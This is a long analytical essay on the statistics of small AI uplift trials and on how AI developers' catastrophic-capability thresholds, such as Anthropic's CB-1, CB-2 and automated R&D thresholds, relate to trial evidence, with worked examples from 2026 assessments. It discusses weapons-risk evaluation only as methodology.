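Generalising to a team's other tasks is easier, because the researcher can often list them. If the researcher draws ten tasks at random from a backlog of sixty, they can use ordinary statistics to estimate a range for the average effect on the other fifty. A second random draw decides which of the ten tasks the team does with AI, which lets the researcher attribute the difference on those tasks to AI. In METR's second developer trial, the participants chose which tasks to submit, so the result did not extend to all their work. When researchers write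 the tasks themselves, they have to judge how well these resemble the real ones.

Nobody can list the people who might misuse a model, so researchers can't draw even four of them at random and have to rely on replication instead.

### Direct and systematic replication

A direct replication repeats an experiment with new cases under nearly the same conditions, to test whether the finding is reliable. In a systematic replication, the researcher deliberately changes something, such as the setting, the kind of participant or part of the intervention, to test how general the finding is. *A proposal for the assessment of replication of effects* (Manolov, Tanious and Fernández‐Castilla, 2022) credits the distinction to Sidman. Direct replication usually happens within one study, for example when a multiple-baseline trial introduces AI to several teams in turn, while systematic replication usually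 takes separate studies.

If a gain reappears with different people and different tasks, it did not depend on the original ones. But if it disappears, the researcher cannot tell whether the new people or the new tasks were responsible. So after a trial on an AI company's own staff, a sensible next step would be to give the same tasks to programmers who rarely use AI.

Before they see the results, researchers also need to decide what counts as a successful replication. Manolov and colleagues leave this to experts, who might require a certain percentage improvement or a certain final level. The choice matters in the staggered trial, where all four invented teams cut their average times by more than a third but only two got below 100 minutes. A researcher interested in uplift would want to use percentage improvement, while someone worried about what people can do with AI might prefer the final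 level.

An average can hide a failure to replicate. Manolov and colleagues replot data from a study that compared two kinds of video training for four autistic adolescents. One participant did better with one kind and another with the other, so neither kind had a replicated advantage.

### Five studies, three research teams, twenty cases

Single-case researchers have a convention for how much replication is enough. In 2010, Kratochwill and colleagues recommended combining results into one summary rating only if at least five papers met the design standards, and those papers came from at least three research teams in three different places and included at least 20 experiments in total. They called these numbers professional conventions that later work might revise.

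*Evidence-Based Practices for Children, Youth, and Young Adults with Autism*, a 2021 review, used nearly the same rule but counted 20 participants instead of 20 experiments. It drew its criteria from several sources, including a 2005 special education paper by Horner and colleagues and earlier work by a division of the American Psychological Association. The choice of what to count makes a large difference, since five trials with four teams each would supply 20 cases but arguably only five experiments.

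The autism review also accepted two high-quality group studies by different research groups as sufficient evidence. By then, the What Works Clearinghouse had begun to combine single-case studies differently. Under its 2020 rules, as summarised in *Approaches for Estimation and Synthesis of Single-Case Studies*, a study's place in a meta-analysis depends on its own design and evidence of experimental control. The 5-3-20 convention is therefore a rule of thumb that some reviewers have kept, not a field-wide standard.

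For uplift research, the requirement for three research teams is probably the hardest to meet and the most useful. Five trials run by one developer on its own models would not meet it, even with a hundred participants. The developer may use the same tasks, instructions and graders each time, so if the graders reject a workable approach in the first trial, they will probably reject it in the other four. Outsiders could find the mistake only if the developer tells them enough about the tasks to repeat the trial.

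### Each participant as a replication

Vision scientists often publish studies of two or three people, some of them members of the laboratory, and generalise from them to human vision. Smith and Little (2018) defend this practice in *Small is beautiful*. They point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that it has held up for more than a century. They concede that famous successes like this show only that small studies can produce lasting knowledge, not that they are usually right.

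Smith and Little mainly argue that many psychological processes are properties of individuals. If researchers measure each person precisely enough to detect an effect in that person alone, a study of six people amounts to six replications. Smith and Little illustrate this with simulated response times from four people, varying how many had an effect. With 400 trials per person in each condition, separate tests detected the effect in more than 90% of the people who had it. A test on the group average did as well only when all four people had the effect. If even one did not, the group test detected it only about 30% of the time.

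The argument works well in vision research because researchers can make people's results very similar. They use practised observers, since people vary most when a task is new. They measure precise quantities, such as the faintest contrast a person can see, and adjust the images so that everyone finds them equally hard. Each observer can also do hundreds of trials without one strongly affecting the next.

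AI uplift meets few of these conditions. The developers in METR's first trial completed about 15 tasks each, too few to measure the effect on each developer precisely. What people learn from AI on one task may help them with the next. People also differ in skill, motivation and experience with AI, any of which could change how much they gain. Researchers could make the results more alike by choosing tasks that take each participant about two hours without AI, but real attacks are not matched to the attacker's ability in this way.

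Practice is the easiest condition for uplift researchers to copy. Several weeks of training with the model would probably make participants more alike. It would also make them better stand-ins for attackers who have months to learn, but worse stand-ins for casual users.

Smith and Little's advice to examine each participant is useful even when people differ. If AI clearly helps two of four teams and not the others, the researcher has learned that the effect depends on something about the team. Smith and Little agree that studying how an effect varies across a population calls for larger samples.

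### From a count to a population

Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, offer a way to generalise from separate tests on a few people. The researcher tests each person for an effect and counts the significant results. Let γ be the share of the population in whom the experiment would correctly detect an effect, and α the test's false positive rate. The probability that a randomly chosen participant has a significant result is then:

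γ + (1 − γ)α

The table applies the method with α = 0.05, assuming beforehand that all values of γ are equally likely. There is then a 95% probability that γ is above the figure in the right-hand column.

| Cases with a significant effect | Lower bound on γ |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 45% |
| 3 of 4 | 31% |
| 4 of 4 | 53% |
| 10 of 12 | 57% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |

Four successes out of four are thus fairly good evidence that AI would detectably help most teams of the same kind, provided the researcher drew the teams at random from that population and had a valid test for each one. Four teams from one company's staff aren't such a random sample. Ten randomised tasks can provide a valid test for a team, but a single random starting week usually can't. Ince and colleagues stress that γ leaves out people whose effect is too small for the experiment to detect, so a low γ may mean only that the test was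 weak.

### Pooling the cases

Counting significant results ignores how large the effects were. Van den Noortgate and Onghena (2024), in *Harnessing Available Evidence in Single-Case Experimental Studies*, describe multilevel models, which use all the measurements from all the cases. For teams whose completion times we put on a logarithmic scale, a simple version is:

log time = (b₀ + u₀) + (b₁ + u₁) × AI + e

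Here AI is 1 for tasks done with AI and 0 for the others. The average team's log time without AI is b₀, and the average effect of AI is b₁. Each team departs from those averages by its own u₀ and u₁, and e is the variation from task to task. Another level can represent differences between studies.

To predict the effect on a new team, we need the standard deviation of u₁, usually written τ, as well as the average effect. Suppose four teams take 38% less time with AI on average, τ is 0.2, and the trial measures each team's effect with a standard error of 0.2. The standard error of the average is then:

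√((0.2² + 0.2²) / 4) = 0.14

The 95% interval for the average saving runs from 18% to 53%. The interval for a fifth team's saving is wider, from 0% to 62%, because that team may differ from the average. Reporting only the narrower interval will make the result look more general than it is.

Even the wider interval assumes that the researcher knows τ. With four teams, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, and with three teams it runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times. These ranges ignore any error in measuring each team's effect, which also makes it harder to separate real differences between teams from noise. In the example, the estimate of τ would be zero about 32% of the time with four teams and 39% of the time with three, compared with 4% for 20 teams. A researcher who accepted that zero would conclude that AI helps every team equally.

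*A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* recommends at least five groups for mixed effects models, which is a low minimum. Van den Noortgate and Onghena report simulations in which estimates of the variation between cases and between studies were off by up to about 50% in small datasets. Adding studies increased power much more than adding cases or measurements to each study. *Single-case design meta-analyses in education and psychology* cites a recommendation of 40 or more studies for estimating the variation between studies.

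Multilevel models also pull each team's estimate towards the average, which Van den Noortgate and Onghena call borrowing strength from the other cases. In the example, a team that showed no gain would have an estimated saving of about 21%. That is a sensible guess if the team was unlucky, but wrong if AI really didn't help it. If the estimate of τ were zero, that team's estimated saving would be the full 38%.

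Pooling enough cases can show who benefits most. *Approaches for Estimation and Synthesis of Single-Case Studies* describes an analysis of 15 studies, covering 79 students with disabilities, that found a writing intervention worked better the longer it lasted, especially for younger students. A similar analysis could show whether uplift grows with experience of AI, if the trials all measured performance the same way.

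### Results that go out of date

Running the 20-week trial with four teams five times in a row would take almost two years. By then the model would be out of date, people would have become better at using AI, and the internet-only condition would probably include better search tools. The fifth trial would therefore be a systematic replication in which three things had changed at once, even if researchers intended it as a direct one.

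One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen a model refuse more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. Another said that researchers often confuse how well people use AI today with how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. A trial with beginners may measure how well people use a model now when a decision depends on how well they would use it with practice.

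Evidence that a model helps usually stays relevant longer than evidence that it does not. Newer models tend to be more capable, so a failure to find uplift from last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. A positive result can also become outdated, for example if developers add safeguards or the comparison group's free tools become just as good.

In METR's February 2026 account of the biology trial, Luca Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test the models released in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. When decision-makers need constant evidence, researchers could run a "continuous" trial, recruiting new participants as new models appear. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding a model is cheap once the participants are there.

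Righetti acknowledges that this works only if a developer can reverse a release decision to some extent. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers if a trial finds a problem, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Even for a model on its own servers, the company has to accept some extra risk for the months until the next trial. Because safeguards also take months to build, he wants companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed. He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts now, since these are harder to design than trials with beginners.

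Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested several ways to make trials more comparable. One is a shared library of standard tasks, which would also make results easier to pool. The library would need regular additions, because later models may train on published tasks and participants may find the answers online. Interviewees also suggested that developers keep fixed versions of their models and give researchers secure access to them.

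Archived models would allow direct replication and help separate the causes of change. If new participants do better with a 2025 model than similar people did in 2025, the model can't be the reason. Either people have become better at using AI or their other tools have improved, and testing an internet-only group in both years would help distinguish the two.

An archived model can also serve as a fixed point of comparison. Suppose each new model makes people 1.25 times as fast as the one before. No single comparison looks dramatic, but after four models people are about 2.4 times as fast. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. Researchers could multiply the four results together, but the errors would accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.4. Comparing the newest model directly with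 the archived one would avoid this accumulation.

The interviewees also proposed standard sets of tools for comparison groups. Researchers could go further and share the comparison group itself. Testing three models separately with 20 people per group takes 120 people, whereas three groups with AI and one shared internet-only group take 80. But the three results would no longer be independent, so if the shared group happens to be weak, all three models will look more helpful than they are. Reusing last year's comparison group would require even fewer participants, but any difference between that group and this year's participants could come from improvements in search engines over the year instead of the new model.

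## What capability thresholds ask of the evidence

How much a trial can show about a capability threshold depends on how the developer worded the threshold. Most thresholds specify who might get help, with what task, and how much help would be dangerous. Some also specify a comparison. Even a well-designed trial can involve different people, a different task or a different comparison from those in the threshold.

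### Anthropic's three thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has three thresholds that an uplift trial might inform. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons.

A model meets CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known types of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A model meets CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing them. This means a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to do what would require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

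The third threshold covers AI that automates research and development (R&D) or dramatically accelerates it. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research. Its models would meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Anthropic does not say for each threshold whether it worries more about missing a dangerous model or raising a false alarm, but the wording and Anthropic's practice suggest the answers in the last column.

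| Threshold | Who gets help | Task | Comparison | Size of help | Error it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Obtain and use a known type of weapon | Tools available in 2023 | "Significant", with no figure | Missing a dangerous model |
| CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Develop and use a novel weapon | A world-leading specialist, and the AI of 2023 | As much as the specialist would give | False alarms from ordinary gains in productivity |
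| Automated R&D, by replacement | Anthropic | All the work of its researchers and research engineers | Its human staff | Full replacement, at up to five times the cost | False alarms |
| Automated R&D, by acceleration | Anthropic | Improving AI models | Progress without significant help from AI | Twice the rate | Noticing the acceleration too late |

"Significantly" in CB-1 refers to practical importance, not statistical significance, and Anthropic doesn't specify how much help is enough. Unless evaluators choose a threshold beforehand, such as a doubling of the success rate, people can argue afterwards that almost any difference does or doesn't qualify.

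Anthropic did set figures for its expert red-teaming, in which specialists work with a model and rate how much it helps. The Claude Mythos Preview system card describes a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. A median of 2 or more would be a meaningful signal for CB-1. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4. Outsiders can check such rules, but the ratings are opinions, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had made them faster. Time saved for experts is also only indirect evidence of how much a model helps beginners, who have much less knowledge for it to build on and are worse at spotting its mistakes.

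The people in a trial may not match the people in the threshold either. Anthropic lists its virology protocol trial under known weapons, but the trial recruited biologists with doctoral-level training, whereas CB-1 concerns people with far less. If these biologists fail with the model's help, less trained people would probably fail too. But their success wouldn't show whether a beginner could succeed, and the model may help them more or less than it would help a beginner.

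The comparison with 2023 creates a further gap between what a trial measures and what the threshold requires. Suppose a team would score 20 points with the tools of 2023, 30 with today's internet and 40 with the new model. A trial with an internet-only group would find a gain of 10 points, but the gain that counts for the threshold is 20. Fixing the baseline year ensures that gradual progress is still counted as the available tools improve. But researchers can't give participants the internet of 2023, so they have to estimate part of the difference without a trial.

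### Other companies and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have chosen different comparisons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the High threshold for biology at meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so OpenAI's hypothetical comparison group has no modern chatbot, while Anthropic's has the best ones of 2023. A model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not the other's.

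That version's High threshold for AI self-improvement was an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. An experiment could come fairly close to testing this by comparing researchers who have the model with researchers who have a human assistant.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its first threshold for weapons of mass destruction by the additional expected harm from helping actors with low to medium resources. Expected harm depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Even a perfect uplift trial can estimate only the change in how often they succeed, so the other two numbers have to come from intelligence analysts and guesswork.

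So far, the law regulates how developers evaluate models more than what the evaluations must show. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists human uplift studies among the methods for evaluating serious risks. It requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but sets no minimum number of participants. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model, but it doesn't prescribe any particular test. A trial with five teams could therefore be part of a compliant assessment under either regime, though a developer might struggle to defend it as valid evidence by itself under the European code.

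Anthropic addresses both regimes in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework covers risks such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic" only for much worse harms, such as threats to human existence. Evidence about a smaller attack could therefore matter for legal compliance without being relevant to CB-1 or CB-2.

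### From significant help to substitution

CB-2 has had its current wording since 26 May 2026. Before then, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In April, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold because they make such teams more productive in general. Anthropic had intended the threshold to require a step change in help, like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and wrote that it would probably revise the text.

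The revision raised the amount of help required but lowered the amount of harm required. Weapons now count if their consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the previous version required far worse consequences.

Rewriting a threshold that a model has arguably crossed looks like moving the goalposts. In Anthropic's favour, it explained the problem before changing the text, and an older version of the policy had set a similarly high threshold, in which a team of entry-level PhD biologists approached the abilities of a state weapons programme. Anthropic also restricted access to some of Claude Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities, although it judged that the model did not meet the new CB-2. The change still matters when comparing assessments, because "does not cross CB-2" meant different things in April and September.

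The new wording also changes what a trial has to measure. Suppose a team scores 30 out of 100 alone, 50 with the model and 80 with a world-leading specialist. Under the old wording, researchers needed to compare the team's scores with and without the model, and a 20-point gain might well be significant help. Under the new wording, they also need to know how much the specialist adds. The specialist adds 50 points and the model adds 20, so the model is not a substitute for the specialist.

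To show that a model *is* a substitute, researchers would have to choose the largest shortfall that still counts as substitution and then show that the true shortfall is smaller. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority trial and use it to test whether a cheaper drug is nearly as good as the standard one. If the two kinds of team are equally good, a trial needs about 13 teams of each kind for an 80% chance of showing substitution when the allowed shortfall is one standard deviation of team scores, and about 50 of each when it is half that. With one per team, 50 is a sizeable share of the few hundred specialists in the world.

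A non-significant result from a small trial is therefore easy to misread in opposite directions under the two wordings. If the trial compares teams with and without AI, readers may conclude that the model gives no help. If it compares teams with AI to teams with a specialist, they may conclude that the model is as good as the specialist, but a non-significant result doesn't establish either conclusion.

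No trial can test all of CB-2, because the threshold covers every step from design to actual use. Researchers can safely test only harmless stand-ins and written plans, so they have to argue separately that success on those would carry over to the real task.

### Why a team trial can't measure a doubling of AI progress

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, so double the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, not an 18-fold one. The rate must also be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

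The first version of this threshold, from February 2026, described compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that "progress" meant progress in overall AI capabilities.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose AI doubles people's speed on tasks that make up half of all research work and leaves the other half unchanged. Total time falls by a quarter, so the organisation works 1.33 times as fast. Even if AI finished its half instantly, the organisation would only be twice as fast. Returns to research effort also diminish. If progress grows with the square root of effort, for example, 1.33 times the effort brings only 1.15 times the progress, and doubling the rate of progress would take four times the effort.

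A one-day trial could help estimate the first number in that chain, the speed-up on particular tasks. The others depend on which tasks limit the pace of research, how much computing power is available for experiments, and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Project Fetch's twofold gap between two teams and the twofold acceleration in the threshold therefore measure different things. The calculation can also underestimate the acceleration, since AI may let researchers run experiments they would never have attempted by hand, and a trial with a fixed list of tasks would miss those experiments.

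The unit in this threshold is a whole organisation, Anthropic, and there is no second Anthropic that could be assigned to work without AI for comparison. In the terms of single-case research, the best available evidence is a long series of measurements on one case. The intervention, AI, was introduced gradually while staff and computing power also increased, and nobody is going to withdraw it.

METR attempted such an analysis in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the analysis took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times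 as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval extends to both sides of 2, so the data don't show whether the rate had doubled. The estimate also varies with the analysis, since other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is even more uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but other explanations remain possible. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

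The threshold is easier to meet than a strict causal test because automation need only be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic determined in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two judgements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, which is the other way to meet the threshold.

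An uplift trial can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Waiting for observations has a drawback too, because the research behind an acceleration is already over by the time benchmark scores show it. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low.

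### Who has to prove what

An inconclusive trial leads to stronger safeguards if the developer must show that its model is below a capability threshold, but not if someone must show that the model is above it. Very small trials are usually inconclusive, so where the burden of proof lies often matters more than the trial's result.

Anthropic has changed its approach several times. The first version of its policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance and a safety buffer, meant to ensure that warning signs would appear well before models became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the specified tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, which clearly put the burden of proof on the developer. The company had decided that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science of evaluation was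 not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

Under this system, Anthropic described evaluations as able to "rule out" or "rule in" a threshold. A rule-out test checks for an ability that a dangerous model would need. A model that fails is below the threshold, but one that passes may still lack other necessary abilities, so passing doesn't rule the threshold in. Anthropic's automated research tasks were rule-out tests, and they stopped being useful when models began to beat the best human scores on all of them. Small trials with people make poor rule-out tests because a few failures can occur even when the true success rate is fairly high.

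In February 2026, while the old system still applied, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This was a sensible response to weak evidence, because the precaution did not depend on the company being right about the threshold.

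Version 3.0 of the policy followed two weeks later. Anthropic still has to address whether its models have crossed each threshold, but it now puts less emphasis on ruling each one in or out and more on the overall level of risk, including the effect of safeguards. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Where strong safeguards are already in place, it may spend less effort deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

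Anthropic also separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers argue strongly that their models won't significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm, which keeps the burden on the developer. But it says it can't commit to following all these recommendations alone, because the world might be less safe if one company stopped while others went ahead.

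Small trials fit more naturally into an overall assessment. A trial with five teams can't be conclusive, but it can shift a judgement that also draws on benchmarks, expert ratings and experience with earlier models. However, several weak pieces of evidence can look like a strong case even if they share a flaw. If a trial, a benchmark and a panel of experts all used the same poorly prompted version of a model, their results could all understate its capabilities.

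Outsiders also find an overall judgement harder to check than a fixed pass mark. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including its own tests. It considered the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, an error that can noticeably change the result of a small survey, and recommended a larger sample.

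### When to add safeguards

A developer can decide what to do about an uncertain threshold without first settling whether a model has crossed it. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer adds safeguards and the model is in fact below the threshold, it pays the cost of needless safeguards, C. If it adds none and the model is above the threshold, it suffers a loss, L, that the safeguards would have avoided, after subtracting what they would have cost. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when:

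(1 − p) × C < p × L, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

The developer should add safeguards once p exceeds 10% if the loss is nine times the cost, or 50% if the two are equal.

A trial affects the decision by changing p. Suppose the developer starts with p at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The trial then gives a result that is three times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 3 to 4, and p rises to 3/7, or about 43%.

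Comparing one team with AI to one without can provide evidence of about this strength. A threshold might be doubling a team's speed on tasks like those in Project Fetch. If log completion times vary between teams with a standard deviation of 0.33, the observed twofold gap is three times as likely if AI doubles a team's speed as if it has no effect. But the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. At 0.5, the gap is only 1.6 times as likely, and the probability that AI doubles a team's speed rises from 20% to 29%. At 0.2, the gap is 20 times as likely, and the probability rises to 83%.

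The starting probability matters just as much. A developer who began with a 5% probability that its model had crossed the threshold would reach only 14% after a result three times as likely with a crossing as without one. The developer should therefore write down, before the trial, its starting probability and how likely each result would be in either case. Otherwise it can adjust these numbers afterwards to suit the decision it prefers.

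With a 43% chance of having crossed the threshold, the model is still more likely to be below it. The result can justify safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold.

The same arithmetic shows when a trial is worth running. Suppose the worrying result has a 60% chance of appearing if the model has crossed the threshold and a 20% chance if it hasn't. If the result doesn't appear, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold would fall from 20% to 11%. The table shows whether the developer should add safeguards in each case.

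| Loss avoided, as a multiple of the cost | Add safeguards above | No trial (20%) | Worrying result (43%) | Reassuring result (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No | No | No |
| 2 | 33% | No | Yes | No |
| 6 | 14% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first and last rows, the trial can't change the decision. For catastrophic risks, the loss may be thousands of times the cost of safeguards, so even a small probability of that loss would justify them, and a weak trial could hardly ever justify removing them. Such a trial might still be useful for other purposes, such as learning which safeguards are needed.

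The rule depends on p and L, and nobody knows either. Two careful assessors could start from values of p as far apart as 2% and 30%, and the value of preventing a catastrophe is a moral question as well as an economic one. If L is large enough, the rule also seems to require every possible safeguard for every model. But needless safeguards harm people, such as scientists whose legitimate questions a model refuses to answer. A developer can adopt the less burdensome safeguards at a low probability and keep the most restrictive for a higher one. The rule won't settle disputes over p and L, but it shows whether people disagree about the evidence or about the stakes.

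Anthropic treats CB-1 in a way that resembles this reasoning, though it does not present the reasoning as a formula. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability. It protected Mythos 5.1 accordingly.

Readers can easily mistake such a precaution for a finding. If a developer adds safeguards at 43%, people who later cite those safeguards as proof that the model was dangerous are treating an uncertain conclusion as settled without any new evidence. Assessors of the next model should start from the 43% and the reasons for it, not from the last model's safeguards.

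## Small team trials in threshold decisions of 2026

Very small exercises featured prominently in two decisions Anthropic made in 2026. In June it assessed whether Claude Mythos 5 met CB-2, the threshold for a model that can substitute for the scarce specialists who develop novel weapons. The test that most strongly suggested it did was an exercise with six teams of two people. In September Anthropic faced the same question about Claude Mythos 5.1 and repeated the exercise with five teams. Both times it concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, although in June it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

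### Specialists against generalists

Anthropic ran a tabletop exercise, in which people work out on paper how they would handle a situation. It paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models, and gave each pair Mythos 5 and 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. A protective task lets researchers test scientific skill without asking anyone to design a weapon. All six biologists had doctorates. Three specialised in plant disease, including two whom Anthropic described as world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists.

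Independent experts graded the plans. Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", and called the exercise the strongest CB-2 signal of any single evaluation.

The generalist teams' taking the top two places is weak evidence that generalists do better with the model. If the two kinds of team were equally good with the model and luck decided the ranking, any two of the six teams would be equally likely to take those places. Of the 15 possible pairs, 3 consist of two generalist teams, so generalists would take both places 20% of the time. Winning on two measures adds little evidence, because the same graders scored the same plans on both.

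But "nullified" means that no difference remains, and showing that requires an equivalence test. Researchers choose beforehand the smallest difference that would matter. The test assumes that the groups differ by at least that much, and researchers conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the data make such a difference implausible. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin in either direction.

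With three teams on each side, that interval extends about 1.7 standard deviations of team scores in both directions. Even if specialists and generalists had achieved the same average, Anthropic could have declared them equivalent only by accepting a margin wider than that. Hardly anyone would call a true lead of 1.7 standard deviations equivalence, because it would put the average specialist team ahead of about 96% of generalist teams.

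Showing substitution requires a little less, since generalists only have to be not much worse. If the largest acceptable shortfall is one standard deviation, a trial with three teams per side has only about a one in four chance of showing that generalists are within that limit, even when the two kinds of team are equally good.

If specialists with the model were one standard deviation better than generalists, generalists would take the top two places, as they did here, about 3% of the time. If the lead were half a standard deviation, they would do so 9% of the time. The result is between six and seven times as likely if the groups are equal as it is with the larger lead. Compared with the smaller lead, it is only a little over twice as likely. So Anthropic had some reason to doubt that specialists kept a large advantage, but little reason to think they kept none.

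These figures depend on the assumption that the teams differed only in the biologist's field and in luck. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be specialists, so the two groups may also have differed in seniority or in how readily they took the model's advice. The AI experts' skill may have differed between the groups too. If pairing was random, there was a 20% chance that the two most skilled AI experts were both paired with generalists.

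### The gap without AI

"Nullified" also describes a change. It implies that specialists would have been ahead without the model and were not ahead with it:

change in the gap = specialists' lead without AI − specialists' lead with AI

Every team had the model, so the exercise measured only the last term. Specialists would presumably do better in their own field without AI, but nobody knows how much better on a 16-hour planning task. If their lead would have been small, the model could have removed little. The gap could also have closed because the specialists did worse than usual. Expert testers found that Mythos 5 favoured complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and a specialist who accepted a complicated design might have written a worse plan than they would have alone.

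Measuring how AI changes specialists' lead over generalists takes four groups, with specialists and generalists each working with and without AI. Three teams per group would double the size of the exercise, but the 95% confidence interval for the change would still extend about 2.7 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had removed a lead of one standard deviation, the researchers would need about 32 teams per group, or nearly 130 in all. They could use fewer teams if each did two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order.

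The missing condition matters less for the threshold itself. CB-2 compares a team using the model with a specialist who has only the AI of 2023, whereas the specialists in the exercise also had Mythos 5. Unless the model made the specialists worse, the generalists faced a harder comparison than the threshold sets. If generalists matched such specialists in a much larger exercise, that would be good evidence of substitution on this task.

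### Forty to ninety-five days

The graders also estimated how long the teams' plans would have taken to produce without AI tools. Their estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5. The teams took 16 hours. If that counts as two working days, they worked about 36 times as fast. If the graders meant days of one person's work, each two-person team used four such days and worked about 18 times as fast.

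No team tried the task without AI, so these numbers measure expert opinion, which may be no more reliable here than it was in METR's first trial. In particular, a grader who reads a long, polished plan may estimate how long that document would take to write, even though a team without AI might have written a shorter plan that was just as good. A language model can quickly produce long, polished text, so length and polish are a poor guide to how much useful work it saved.

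Even one team working without AI could have tested the estimate of at least 40 days. If it had produced a plan of similar quality in ten days, the estimate would have been too high for at least some teams. Failing to do so in ten days would have revealed much less about the estimate.

It is reasonable to believe that Mythos 5 saved these teams a lot of time, because the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for there to be no speed-up. But specialists and generalists both had the model, and making both faster does not mean that one group can replace the other. CB-2 deliberately excludes ordinary productivity gains.

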